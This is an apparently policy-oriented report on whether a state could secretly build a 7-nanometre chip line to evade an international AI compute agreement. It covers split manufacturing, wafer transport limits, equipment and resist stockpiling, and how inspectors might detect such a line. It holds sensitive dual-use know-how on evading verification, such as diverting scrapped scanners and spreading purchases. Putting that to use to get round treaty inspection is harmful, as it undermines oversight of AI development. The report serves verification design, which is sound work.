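Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026. Its chief executive says its prototype source can already help inspect chips for defects and develop resists (*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026)). Both are normal research uses, so an inspector who found an EUV source in an institute could not conclude that anyone there was building a scanner.

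Public records still expose companies that want to avoid notice. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm with no website, is leading production of Chinese immersion DUV machines. A source gave Reuters the name, and Potkin used corporate and recruitment records to find the firm's owners and an address it shares with a known lithography start-up (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*).

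There has also been at least one apparent false alarm. In June 2026, after a report that American officials feared an ASML EUV machine had reached China, the company said it had never shipped one there (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Liu thinks such a machine would be hard to move unseen because it weighs 180 tonnes, travels by cargo plane and takes a long time to install. Engineers who assemble a prototype from salvaged parts don't have to ship a complete machine.

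### What makes a research site easy or hard to watch

Scientists normally publish their work, and their papers are more informative than most factory records. The quantum computing paper cited above gives the exact model and settings of the electron-beam writer used. Analysts could list much of a university's equipment without visiting by collecting such details from its papers.

A productive group that stops publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and correctly guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. But researchers also stop publishing because they join a company or lose a grant, so a halt in publications is only a reason to look more closely.

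High turnover makes universities bad places to keep secrets. If a cleanroom has 300 users and a third leave each year, 500 people who know its machines will have left within five years, some of them for jobs abroad. Visiting scientists add to the risk. The Shenzhen project dealt with this by using employees in a closed compound instead of students on a campus, which protected the secret but gave up the innocent appearance of an ordinary university. Outsiders have difficulty tracking the specialists, and European privacy laws limit even ASML's ability to track its former engineers.

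Purchases are the more serious weakness. Research institutes buy single machines of many types, which is also what a minimum production line needs. Many countries let them import scientific instruments free of duty, and a treaty might similarly exempt small research purchases from its controls. If 30 institutes each bought five extra tools, no single order would look odd, but the total would be 150 tools, the lower end of the estimate for a whole line. Inspectors would have to add up purchases across the country and check that each tool was still where the supplier had delivered it. An exemption could help them if it required every buyer to register the machine, its location and its purpose.

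Funding records are less reliable. Civilian grants and public tenders often name the equipment, but a state can hide purchases in its defence budget, and research budgets are large enough to conceal substantial spending. A new cleanroom with no visible grant, or with running costs far higher than its published research would explain, would at least justify a visit.

On-site inspectors would find it harder to account for wafers in a research facility than in a commercial fab. Researchers stop many runs halfway, break wafers open to examine them and change recipes from week to week, so there is no normal scrap rate to compare with. Chip production would look different because it is repetitive. The baseline would send 300 identical wafers through the whole process every month, using the same masks each time. A pilot line seldom has a reason to do that for long, and the repetition would show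 up in its machine logs.

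## Could the steps of chipmaking be spread across several sites?

A state that cannot find one good hiding place for 150 to 300 machines might look for several smaller ones, as China did for its electronics factories in the 1960s and 1970s. Modern chip companies also divide their work among firms and countries, but they nearly always do so before or after the fab steps, which are much harder to divide.

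### The cuts that industry already makes

Most fabs buy their blank wafers and masks from other companies, and leave memory, packaging and final tests to other plants. This works because the items shipped are stable and make the trip only once. Blank wafers keep for months in a sealed box, and a hard protective layer covers the wiring on finished wafers. The 80 or so masks for a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV are glass plates about 15 centimetres square, and the set would fit in a small van.

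A hidden fab could split up the work in all of these ways, but it would still need the estimated 150 to 300 machines, because that estimate already leaves out mask making, memory and packaging. Each split also adds people who could leak the secret. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), from NDIA, an American defence industry association, warns that someone could copy a chip's design at every stage between the designer and the finished wafer, including the mask shop. The warning concerns foreign spies, but a state hiding a fab would have the same worry about its own mask makers.

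A state could also divide the chip instead of the process. NDIA describes splitting one design into two or more chips made at different fabs, which raises costs and reduces performance somewhat. The circuits that connect a processor to memory and to other chips gain little from an advanced node, so a declared mature-node fab could make them as a separate die. If those circuits took up a quarter of an H100-size design, the hidden fab would need about 175 wafers a month instead of 300, because the remaining die would be smaller and more likely to work. The hidden fab would still need nearly every type of machine.

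### Why wafers keep going back

A fab repeats its cycle of steps for every patterned layer, so a wafer keeps returning to lithography. A state could therefore divide the work in two ways, by type of tool or by stage of production.

If the state puts the scanners at one site and everything else at another, each wafer for a chip with 80 masks travels to the scanners and back 80 times. If one site instead makes the transistors and another adds the wiring, each wafer travels once, or twice if a third site adds the last few layers. The table compares these options for the baseline of 300 wafers a month, which fill 12 boxes of 25. It assumes that each journey takes six hours, including packing and unpacking, and leaves one chip-killing particle on each wafer.

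| | By tool type | By stage, one cut | By stage, two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys per wafer | 160 | 1 | 2 |
| Box journeys a month | 1,920 | 12 | 24 |
| Travel time per wafer | 40 days | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Working H100-size dies | 7 percent | 44 percent | 43 percent |

The last row uses the earlier yield formula. One particle on a 300-millimetre wafer adds 0.0014 defects per square centimetre, but 160 particles add 0.23, more than twice the 0.1 that the baseline assumes for the whole process. The number of particles is a guess, and careful packing might reduce it. Even if it did, splitting by tool type would send 64 boxes a day between two buildings that are meant to appear unconnected.

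A state with one very good scanner could compromise by sending wafers to it only for the finest layers. If a chip needed 15 EUV exposures, each wafer would make 30 journeys (15 each way), so the 12 boxes a month would require 12 box journeys a day.

### Where a wafer can be cut by stage

The most natural place to split the process is between making the transistors and adding the wiring. Fabs already keep many copper tools apart from transistor tools, so a state would have to duplicate less equipment than it might seem. It would mainly need extra scanners and measuring machines, which the two stages often share.

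The way chips are wired limits where the process can be split between sites. Advanced fabs make copper wiring by etching a trench for each wire and a hole, called a via, down to the layer below, then filling both with metal at once. Perez and Pagliarini (2020) point out in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that the same fab must therefore make a wire and the vias beneath it. The first site can stop after a layer of wires but not after a layer of vias.

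The lowest wires are also nearly as hard to print as the transistors. *Concerted Wire Lifting* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 45-nanometre process in which the wires in the first three metal layers repeat every 130 to 140 nanometres, and those in the next three every 280. The spacing then jumps to 800 and finally to 1,600. The paper recommends splitting production between fabs just below one of these jumps, so that the second fab needs only the equipment for the wider spacing.

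Suppose 35 of the hidden line's 80 masks form the transistors and their contacts, 30 form the finest wiring and 15 form the coarser wiring above. If the state splits the line after the transistors, the two sites have similar workloads, but both need immersion scanners and the tools for multiple patterning, so the state has to buy its rarest machines twice. If it splits the line before the coarser wiring, the second site needs only 4,500 exposures a month, which an older scanner could finish in about a day. But the first site still uses 65 of the 80 masks and houses nearly all the machines that are hardest to obtain.

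A state might avoid building a second hidden site by sending wafers to a declared 28-nanometre fab for the coarse wiring, since such a fab already prints lines of that size. This is a more plausible use of dispersal than scattering tools, but it would expose the wafers to inspectors. Wafers normally arrive at a fab blank, so monitors at the gate could ask about any that already had patterns.

### How long a wafer can wait

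Some half-finished surfaces stay good for weeks, while others spoil within minutes, too soon to reach another site. The limits below are typical, but each fab sets its own by experiment.

| State of the wafer | What goes wrong | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resist exposed but not yet baked | Ammonia neutralises the acid that forms the image | Minutes |
| Silicon cleaned before epitaxy | Oxide grows back and spoils the new crystal | One to a few hours |
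| Freshly etched surface | Residues react with moisture and form crystals or corrode metal | Hours to a day |
| Bare copper after polishing | The copper oxidises and corrodes | Hours to a day |
| Wiring sealed under silicon nitride | Very little | Weeks or more |

Because of the first limit, fabs bolt the machines for coating, baking and developing resist directly to the scanner, and a state that divided its fab by tool type would still have to keep those machines together. The second limit rules out moving wafers between sites after the cleaning bath and before the epitaxy machine.

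Engineers often discover limits on how long wafers can wait between steps by losing wafers. In *Process queue time control, reactive or proactive?* (2018), Yu, Bauman and colleagues describe three such limits that their fab discovered in just the part of the process that forms the silicon regions for the transistors. They describe queue-time control as a trade-off between defects and tool use, because a machine kept free for urgent wafers processes fewer wafers overall. A line split across several sites would start with the known limits and probably discover others once lorries carried wafers between sites.

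Travel also makes queues harder to manage. In an example from INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs*, wafers must reach the next step within 24 hours, and that step takes an hour per batch. So no more than 24 batches should be waiting, and preferably fewer in case the machine breaks down. If the wafers first had to travel for six hours, the maximum would fall to 18, and the fab would also have to allow for traffic delays.

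### What nitrogen can and cannot do

Fabs can extend some limits by filling the sealed pods with nitrogen, which removes most of the oxygen, moisture and acid vapour. A simple model shows how much this might help. If contaminant molecules hit the wafer at random and a fixed share of them stick, the time until the surface is too dirty is:

waiting time = N ÷ (s × n × v ÷ 4)

Here N is the number of molecules per unit area that the process can tolerate, s is the chance that a molecule sticks, n is the number of molecules per unit volume of gas, and v is their average speed. If a vapour is present at one part per billion, its molecules move at 300 metres a second and one in a million sticks, 10¹² molecules would build up on each square centimetre in about an hour and a half. If nitrogen cut the concentration to a hundredth of that level, the same build-up would take about six days. Real surfaces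 behave less simply, so the yield chapter of an industry roadmap, IRDS (2024), lists separate modelled times for different contaminants and process stages.

The model also includes only vapour from outside, but wafers and pods give off contaminants too. *Yield enhancement through new solutions for queue time containment* (2008) reports that moisture and volatile acids collected between the wafers in a pod and made crystals grow on them. Pumping the pod down to a vacuum worked best and raised yield by up to 7 percent. Gas also flows unevenly around 25 closely spaced wafers. *Control of Wafer Slot-Dependent Outgassing Defects during Semiconductor Manufacture Processes* (2019) found that the number of defects depended strongly on a wafer's slot in the pod.

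Ordinary pods also leak, so a lorry would need a nitrogen supply on board or a tighter container. Good equipment might extend a limit of several hours to a day or more. Nitrogen would not stop the image in undeveloped resist from blurring as the acid spreads, and it would protect the wafer much less well than sealing it under a solid film before it left.

### Knocks, dirt and alignment

Wafer makers ship blank wafers around the world by air, so transport need not break many of them. A 300-millimetre wafer is less than a millimetre thick, and suppliers use boxes that grip its edge to stop it from rattling. But a wafer with unfinished transistors that picks up a few particles may not survive the cleaning bath used for blank wafers. The outside of the box also has to be clean before it enters the next cleanroom.

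Alignment is a bigger problem, because every scanner distorts its patterns slightly and no two do so in quite the same way. Independent errors combine like this:

total error = √(a² + b²)

If a scanner can place a pattern within 2 nanometres of one it printed earlier, and switching to another scanner adds an independent mismatch of 2.5 nanometres, the combined error is about 3.2 nanometres. That slightly exceeds the roughly 3 nanometres that a layer of a 7-nanometre chip can tolerate when it is made in several passes. Fabs reduce the mismatch by printing test wafers on both machines and correcting one to match the other. Two distant sites would have to exchange test wafers regularly, and repeat the work whenever either scanner had a major repair.

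Wafers must also settle at the right temperature after a journey. If a wafer is a tenth of a degree warmer than it was at the previous exposure, points near its edge move by about 39 nanometres. Scanners can measure and correct an even expansion, but not every uneven one.

A cut at the coarse wiring relaxes these demands. Perez and Pagliarini give a basic rule for whether one fab's vias will fit on another fab's wires:

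width of wire ≥ width of via + 2 × margin on each side

If the second fab makes vias 200 nanometres wide and needs a margin of 30 nanometres on each side, the wires beneath must be at least 260 nanometres wide. That margin allows far more error than the finest layers do. Newer processes have more complicated rules, but a state that controlled both sites could design their rules to match from the start.

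### Finding a fault that began somewhere else

*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property (2019)* claims that splitting production between the transistors and the wiring adds only wafer preparation and shipping to the supply chain. That preparation can go badly wrong. Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues describe a case in *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs* in which one foundry made a chip's transistors and first four metal layers, a second foundry added the other four, and every die on every wafer failed.

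The team, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the chip company Novati, found two causes. Dies near the centre of the wafer had broken connections because the second foundry's etch had cut through a thin protective film, and a hot cleaning step had then oxidised the copper beneath. Dies near the edge had short circuits, mostly caused by the handover. The first foundry had sealed the wafers under 35 nanometres of silicon nitride. The second placed them face down on a vacuum holder to roughen their backs, which damaged the seal and added particles.

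The results were confusing because the damage began in the fourth metal layer but produced faults higher up. In one place, cleaning fluid had apparently leaked through holes in the seal and dissolved the copper from a wire. The hollow wire collapsed, the surface above it sagged, and copper pooled in the dip and joined two wires in the next layer. Heat imaging pointed to a different area on each die. The engineers located the faults only after increasing the power of their laser probe tenfold, which risked destroying the evidence.

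Thicker protective films and a gentler etch fixed the broken connections. To address the short circuits, the first foundry replaced its seal with three layers totalling 470 nanometres, and the second stopped using the vacuum holder. These two changes were promising but unfinished when the team published. All of the damage came from the second foundry treating a delicate surface as if it were an ordinary one, not from the road journey.

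A hidden line would have the same difficulty, with more at stake. Engineers usually trace a fault by looking for a machine that processed all the bad wafers, which requires complete records from both sites. The patent *Testing integrated circuits during split fabrication* explains that the transistors are not yet wired together when they leave the first site, so nobody can test a whole circuit there. If the first useful test came six weeks later at the second site, a fault could affect 450 wafers before anyone noticed. The state could share data over a network or send engineers back and forth, but either would create a link between the sites that an intelligence agency could find.

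### The American split-manufacturing programme

Most of the research on splitting a chip's manufacture between fabs comes from an attempt to keep secrets from one of them. According to Perez and Pagliarini, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed the idea to the Pentagon's research agency around 2006. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, later took it up. It planned to have an advanced foreign fab make the transistors and a trusted American fab add enough of the wiring that the foreign fab could not understand or sabotage the chip.

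In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, from the programme's launch event, Polla (2011) proposed starting at 130 nanometres and working towards 22 over about four years. The foreign fab would use 15 to 25 masks and the American one only 1 to 8. He also warned that the first metal layers need as advanced a fab as the transistors.

The tests showed that such chips can work. Patnaik and colleagues list a programmable chip with 1.3 million transistors, a 130-nanometre process involving IBM and GlobalFoundries, and a 28-nanometre process that Samsung divided between Austin, Texas, and South Korea. Perez and Pagliarini report that several demonstrations had almost no faults and lost about 5 percent in performance. These results are encouraging for a state that wants to split a fab, but a defect rate too low to notice on a small test chip could ruin most dies as large as the H100, which has 80 billion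 transistors, about 60,000 times as many as the programmable chip.

Companies have been slow to adopt the method, which Patnaik and colleagues attribute to worries about cost and yield. NDIA's reviewers, who included staff from Sandia and Novati, concluded in 2017 that the method would not be practical in the near future for chips that need a trusted source. They argued that every new pairing of fabs is in effect a new process that engineers must develop and qualify, and that the two companies would have to share some of their most sensitive information. A state that owned both sites could order them to share it, but would still have to develop the process.

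### Memory wafers that cross the sea

The best evidence that part-finished wafers can be shipped between sites in large numbers comes from SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker. The company wanted to install EUV scanners at its fab in Wuxi, China, but American officials opposed sending them there, according to a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2021). SK Hynix instead does the EUV steps in South Korea and the rest in Wuxi, according to an ETNews article reposted by SemiWiki (2026).

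SK Hynix's Wuxi fab can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, and about 90 percent of them use a process that needs EUV. If the fab is full, at least 160,000 wafers a month travel between China and South Korea, in about 6,500 boxes. ETNews mentions the complexity and the freight costs, but SK Hynix would be unlikely to make so much of its memory this way if the journey ruined many wafers.

This is strong evidence that distance alone does not prevent a split, even one that interrupts the process for lithography, but it is weaker evidence that a secret processor fab could be split the same way. Memory dies are much smaller than an H100 and have spare cells to replace faulty ones, so they can survive more particles. This type of memory also uses EUV for very few layers, whereas a processor might need it for 15. SK Hynix already knew how to run both sites well when it began, and it has no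 reason to hide its shipments from customs.

### Would several sites be harder to find?

Splitting the fab would make each building less conspicuous. If a line with 4,000 square metres of cleanroom were divided between two sites, each might need 2,300 square metres because some machines would have to be duplicated. At 2 to 3 kilowatts per square metre, each site would draw about 5 to 7 megawatts instead of 8 to 12, which is unremarkable for a factory. Each cleanroom would also be smaller than the one at Sargans. But both sites would need ultrapure water, gas supplies, exhaust treatment, guards and engineers on every shift.

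More sites also give observers more chances. If each has the same independent chance p of discovery in a year, the chance that observers find at least one of n sites is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a single large fab has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year. Splitting it into two smaller sites would lower the overall chance of discovery only if the chance for each site were below about 10.6 percent. With three sites, it would have to be below about 7.2 percent. Dividing a fab in two might halve the risk of detection by satellite, but not the risk that an engineer talks, because the total number of engineers would rise.

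The formula also makes dispersal look better than it is, because the sites would not be independent. Inspectors who found a cleanroom full of wafers with transistors and no wiring would know that another site existed. They could follow the first site's lorries, question its drivers and compare its boxes with those at other plants. Closing either site would also stop all production. To keep producing after such a loss, the state would need two complete lines, each with at least 150 machines.

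Splitting the work might still keep some of the staff ignorant. That was the purpose of the American programme, but researchers have found ways around it. Design software places connected parts close together, so the positions of the transistors hint at the missing wires. Researchers correctly guessed 96 percent of the missing connections in an attack described in a conference abstract on SemiWiki. Workers at a hidden site would need far less than that to become suspicious, because the size of the dies alone would be a clue in either half of the process.

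An agreement could make dispersal riskier by requiring states to report every transfer of part-finished wafers between fabs, along with the codes on the wafers. Companies such as SK Hynix could still make legal transfers, and inspectors could check that each wafer arrived at its reported destination. A single unreported box of patterned wafers would then justify a search for the fabs at both ends of its journey.

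## Does hiding the building help if equipment and materials are tracked?

Building a chip line inside a mountain, in a solar factory or at a second site can hide it from satellites, but the firm that sold the lithography scanner still has a record of the sale. A few of the items a fab needs could have come from only one or two firms in the world. How useful sales records are to a verifier depends on who makes the item, how long it can be stored, and whether the state has a legal reason to buy it.

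### What has to arrive

The table is for a hidden 7-nanometre line that starts 700 wafers a month, roughly the middle of the range that would match 100,000 H100s a year. The line uses multiple patterning, so it needs no EUV scanner, but the table includes one for comparison. The supplier counts are approximate and leave out Chinese firms, and the times are rough estimates.

| Item | Main suppliers outside China | How long a stock could last | Other sources |
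|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 1 | About a year without the maker's parts | None that works yet |
| Immersion DUV scanner | 2 | 20 years with parts | Declared mature fabs |
| Etching and deposition tools | About 6 | 20 years with parts | Domestic toolmakers, second-hand dealers |
| Measuring and inspection tools | About 5 | 10 to 20 years with parts | Second-hand dealers |
| Scanner parts | Mostly the scanner's maker | About 5 years with two donor machines | Parts ordered for declared scanners |
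| Immersion photoresist | About 6 | 6 to 12 months | Declared fabs' supplies |
| Masks | 3, plus chipmakers' own mask shops | Years for each design | A state-owned mask shop |
| Gases and acids | Dozens | Months to years | Domestic chemical industry |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | Many years | A domestic memory maker |

Scanners and etchers can work for 20 years or more with maintenance, so a state has to obtain them only once. The count at the start of an agreement is therefore very important, because if inspectors miss a scanner then, no later sale will reveal it.

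### Keeping a scanner running

By the earlier figures, the hidden line would make 24,500 immersion exposures a month, only a quarter of what one scanner can do. Light use helps a secret operator because many parts wear out with use rather than age. The chambers in the scanner's laser, for example, last for a certain number of pulses:

chamber life in years = pulses a chamber can stand ÷ (pulses per exposure × exposures per year)

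Suppose a chamber lasts 30 billion pulses, and exposing one wafer takes 36,000 (90 fields at 400 pulses each). A busy commercial scanner would wear out its chambers in about eight months. The hidden scanner's chambers would last nearly three years, so three spare sets would keep it running for more than a decade.

Parts that fail at random are harder to plan for. Suppose a scanner contains 50 types of module that only its maker can supply, and each type fails about once in 20 years. That is 2.5 failures a year, so a scanner without spares would stop after about five months on average. If the state has one spare of each type, the chance that it never runs out of any of them is:

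chance = [e^(−m) × (1 + m)]⁵⁰

Here m is the average number of failures of each type over the period. Over five years m is 0.25, and the chance with one spare of each type is 26 percent. With two spares of each type, it rises to 90 percent. The actual chance would be higher because engineers could repair some modules themselves. Even so, a state that wanted one reliable scanner would be wise to hide three and take two apart as needed.

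The state could also divert parts from its legal fabs. If those fabs ran 50 scanners, they would order about 125 of these modules a year, give or take 11 by chance. Another two or three for a hidden machine would not stand out. An agreement could close this gap by requiring fabs to return every failed module, with its serial number, before the maker sends a replacement. Makers could also alert inspectors when someone orders a part for a scanner that the records list as stored or scrapped.

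### Materials that run out

Photoresist is the hardest material to stockpile, because makers usually guarantee it for only six months to a year, even when refrigerated. A hidden line could test expired bottles and use the ones that still worked, but a stockpile probably wouldn't stay usable for several years.

The line would need very little resist. At 2 millilitres per exposure, 24,500 immersion exposures use 49 litres a month, or about 13 one-gallon bottles. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At the same rate per wafer, SMIC would use about 4,200 litres a month, so the hidden line would add just over 1 percent to SMIC's orders. A state with no legal immersion fab would find it much harder to explain buying any immersion resist.

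James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports that Chinese suppliers hold under 1 percent of the market for this type of resist. So small a share is a serious weakness for an industry, but a hidden line could run on resist from a tiny domestic supplier if it were good enough. A bad batch might ruin a month's wafers, since a line this small has little else to compare it with.

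Masks are easier to store. One set can serve a chip design for years if staff clean it carefully. The state would need new masks whenever it changed the design or corrected the process, so it would want its own mask shop and a stock of blank plates.

Most gases and acids come from many suppliers, and a country with a large chemical industry can make them itself, although reaching the required purity takes experience. But some of the compounds for atomic-layer deposition come from only a few firms. Some dopant gases also decompose slowly in their cylinders, so the line would need fresh supplies of them.

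High-bandwidth memory can be stored for years and takes up little space, so the main difficulty would be buying a large stock without being noticed. Once an agreement took effect, the three established makers would presumably be monitored, so the state would have to rely on its stock or on a domestic memory company.

### What researchers think of covert fabs

Most researchers who have considered covert fabs doubt that one is feasible today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, and still conclude that a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build. They prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor.

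MIRI, which published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, defends the same view in a later post about cheating. The post describes the supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", but acknowledges that China has an emerging chain of its own. Its author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. Even a small secret fab could prevent that fall. If 100,000 hidden chips each lasted four years, 25,000 would fail every year, and a line making about 75 wafers of H100-class chips a month could replace them.

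Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs will probably remain infeasible for some years, so they don't consider the gap urgent. If monitors lost confidence in chip tracking, governments could still stop production at the handful of known fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, to prepare for a time when AI needs less computing. Only two of the eight proposals they compare include export controls on that equipment.

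In 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China put almost all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that establishing control over new chips is "easy" because so few companies design them and so few factories make them. This is a good argument for auditing known factories, but it does not address whether a state could run an unknown one.

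One critic of the scenario proposed going further and destroying the advanced fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for making them. The critic argued that governments could watch for new fabs more easily than they could control research on algorithms, because fabs are physical objects. The critic estimated that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed.

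The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret programme with 100,000 processors could matter more in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The critic was less worried, because spies would probably find such a programme and most of its processors would break after about five years. A secret fab would undermine the second point by replacing the broken processors. It would also be more valuable in the critic's world than in Plan A, where legal computing power keeps growing and so the hidden share shrinks.

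Much of this optimism rests on how hard it would be to copy the whole supply chain in secret. A state with a legal chip industry could instead run its suppliers openly and divert about 1 percent of what they delivered, if it could also obtain the machines.

### How far China can supply itself

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes in a report that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants because of its weakness in manufacturing equipment. These limits matter a great deal for commercial competition but less for a secret production line, which would need to match only about 1 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity.

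SMIC's progress still owes a lot to foreign machines. It overcame a bottleneck at 7 nanometres by acquiring American deposition tools and other equipment, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, which summarises a report by the American think tank CSIS. SMIC could have imported some of this equipment legally for older production lines.

American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China. If a hidden line did the same, half of its 150 to 300 tools would have no foreign sales record. The foreign tools would probably include the scanners and the best inspection machines, which Chinese firms are weakest at making. The forecast covers fabs for all kinds of chips, so a 7-nanometre line may have a smaller share of Chinese tools.

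China's first domestic immersion scanners are the most important test of this forecast. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by 30 July. They are DUV, not EUV, and chipmakers still have to prove that they work in production.

The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* cites a plan to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. If both reports are right, Aishengna had delivered its planned output for 2026 by the end of July. The newspaper calls this mass production, but *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) calls it limited, which seems a better description of five machines. Li puts Aishengna's registered capital at about $1 billion, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

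The scanners' quality is much less certain. The Straits Times' source says they need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* is more sceptical. Aishengna absorbed engineers from SMEE, an older Chinese scanner company. The expert says SMEE has repeatedly promised, for about ten years, to deliver a 28-nanometre scanner within six months, but its best series-produced machine was for 90 nanometres.

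A scanner that is good enough for 28 nanometres may not be good enough for 7, because multiple patterning needs much better alignment. The headline of James's article dates the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nanometres to 2038. A secret line might start earlier, because it could use a slower and less reliable machine than a commercial fab would accept, but it would still need accurate alignment.

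Domestic scanners could help a secret 7-nanometre line even if the line never used them. A legal 28-nanometre fab could replace an ASML machine with a Chinese scanner, report the ASML machine as worn out, and send it to the hidden site. Inspectors should therefore watch the destruction of any scanner that a fab says it is scrapping, or at least of its lens.

The Chinese scanners could also matter if AI chips no longer needed an advanced node. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip first used in 2015, was made at 28 nanometres. It peaked at 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 22 would match one H100. Its die was at most 331 square millimetres, so the earlier formulas give about 127 working chips per wafer. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 1,400 wafers a month, twice as many as the example line starts.

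This comparison overstates the older chip's usefulness, because that chip could run finished AI systems but not train them, and its memory was slow. A 28-nanometre chip for training might need several times as many wafers, and the data centre would use much more electricity. But if a dangerous system needed far less computing, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect will happen, a state might be able to make the chips on a simpler line with mostly domestic tools. An agreement that defined AI chips only by their node would not cover these chips.

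### Tools acquired before and after an agreement

A verifier's chances depend on when the state got its machines and who made them.

| | Acquired before the agreement | Acquired after it |
|---|---|---|
| State that imports its tools | The maker has a sales record, but the state may have moved the machine. | Someone abroad has to break the rules, and the buyer may have to install the machine without the maker's help. |
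| State that makes its own tools | Inspectors depend on the domestic toolmaker's records. | Inspectors have to monitor the toolmaker and its main suppliers. |

Importing tools after the agreement would be the hardest route. The state would need a seller willing to break the rules, perhaps a second-hand dealer or a fab in another country. It might get etching tools this way, but it would struggle to get a working immersion scanner and the parts to maintain it.

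Buying early would be much easier, because the purchases would be legal and have an innocent explanation. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by 20,000 wafers a month in 2027. If a plant making 50,000 wafers a month has 2,000 tools, as assumed earlier, this growth would require about 800 tools. A hidden line's 150 to 300 tools would be a noticeable share of one year's purchases, but less than a tenth of four years' purchases at that pace.

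Inspectors would then have to find those machines by checking sales records against what was in the fabs. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The same rate would be poor for scanners, because if a country had imported 400 immersion scanners, the missing 1.5 percent would be six, enough for two hidden lines with three machines each. Inspectors should be able to do better with scanners, but would probably do worse with etching and deposition tools, which are easier to resell.

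A domestic toolmaker creates a different problem, because the same government controls the seller, the buyer and the records. If Aishengna built 20 scanners in 2027 and recorded only 17, the other three would be enough for a hidden line, assuming they worked well. Foreign customs records would show at most the imported parts.

Inspectors would have to treat the scanner factory as a declared site, count the machines leaving it, and check the supply of lenses and lasers. Each scanner needs a projection lens that takes specialists months to make and test, so lenses would be good to count. A state could also hide the toolmaker, as China did with the laboratory that built its EUV prototype. But then it would have to conceal a second set of engineers and suppliers before it could equip the fab.

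## What happened when China and the Soviet Union hid or dispersed their electronics industries?

Between 1964 and 1980, the Chinese government built electronics factories in remote valleys, along with factories to equip them. A state that hid both a fab and the factory that makes its tools would be repeating this on a small scale. The Soviet Union instead gathered many of its chip engineers in a new town near Moscow and limited what outsiders could learn about their work. Germany scattered its aircraft industry during the Second World War, then moved parts of it underground. These governments were worried about bombers and spies, not treaty inspectors, but a secret fab could face many of the same problems with staff, transport and quality.

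### The Third Front

On 27 May 1964, Mao Zedong summoned Deng Xiaoping and a few other leaders to discuss a draft five-year plan that favoured the coast and consumer goods. Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign* reports that Mao disapproved because the plan did not deal with the growing danger from abroad. Most Chinese industry was near the eastern seaboard, where a few air strikes could have crippled it. Mao wanted a second, self-sufficient industrial base in the interior, which planners called the Third Front.

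The programme took nearly 40 percent of the national budget for capital construction between 1964 and 1980 (Kendall and Meyskens, *Afterlives of the Third Front*, 2024). An estimated 4 million urban workers moved inland, and 11 million villagers worked as temporary builders (Kendall, *Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project*, 2025).

The central government wanted key factories to be "adjacent to mountains, dispersed, and hidden". Some were built in caves. The largest of these was a nuclear weapons plant near Chongqing, where digging began in 1966. The government never finished it, and it has been open to tourists since 2010.

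Officials applied the siting rule unevenly. In August 1964 a planning meeting reserved it for a small number of the most advanced defence projects, but did not define which ones qualified. The Yaguang semiconductor factory was built in the industrial east of Chengdu, despite an order to avoid existing industrial centres. Coastal provinces also built their own mountain factories, known as the Small Third Front. *The Third Front after Sixty Years* (2024) mentions that Shandong's Small Third Front included a substantial electronics industry.

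### Choosing a site for Factory 4504

The planning of one equipment factory shows how fear of bombing could override engineering. In November 1968 the ministry in charge of electronics ordered Factory 709, in Shaanxi, to set up Factory 4504 in Hubei to make production machines for the electronics industry. In *三线建设初期的工厂筹建* ("Preparing to build a factory in the early Third Front"), the historian Hu Yuehan used minutes of the factory's meetings and interviews with former staff to reconstruct what happened next.

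The official responsible for construction suggested a site fairly near a road or railway, since the factory's work was not especially secret. The chief of staff of the provincial military command told him he had no sense of war readiness, because roads and railways were military targets. The official had to make a formal self-criticism. The search team then rejected a flat site because bombers might attack a large substation nearby, and another site because bombing might burst a reservoir. It finally chose a hillside 15 kilometres from the county town of Nanzhang. Planners could not choose a site for a modern fab this way, because the fab would need the substation and probably the reservoir.

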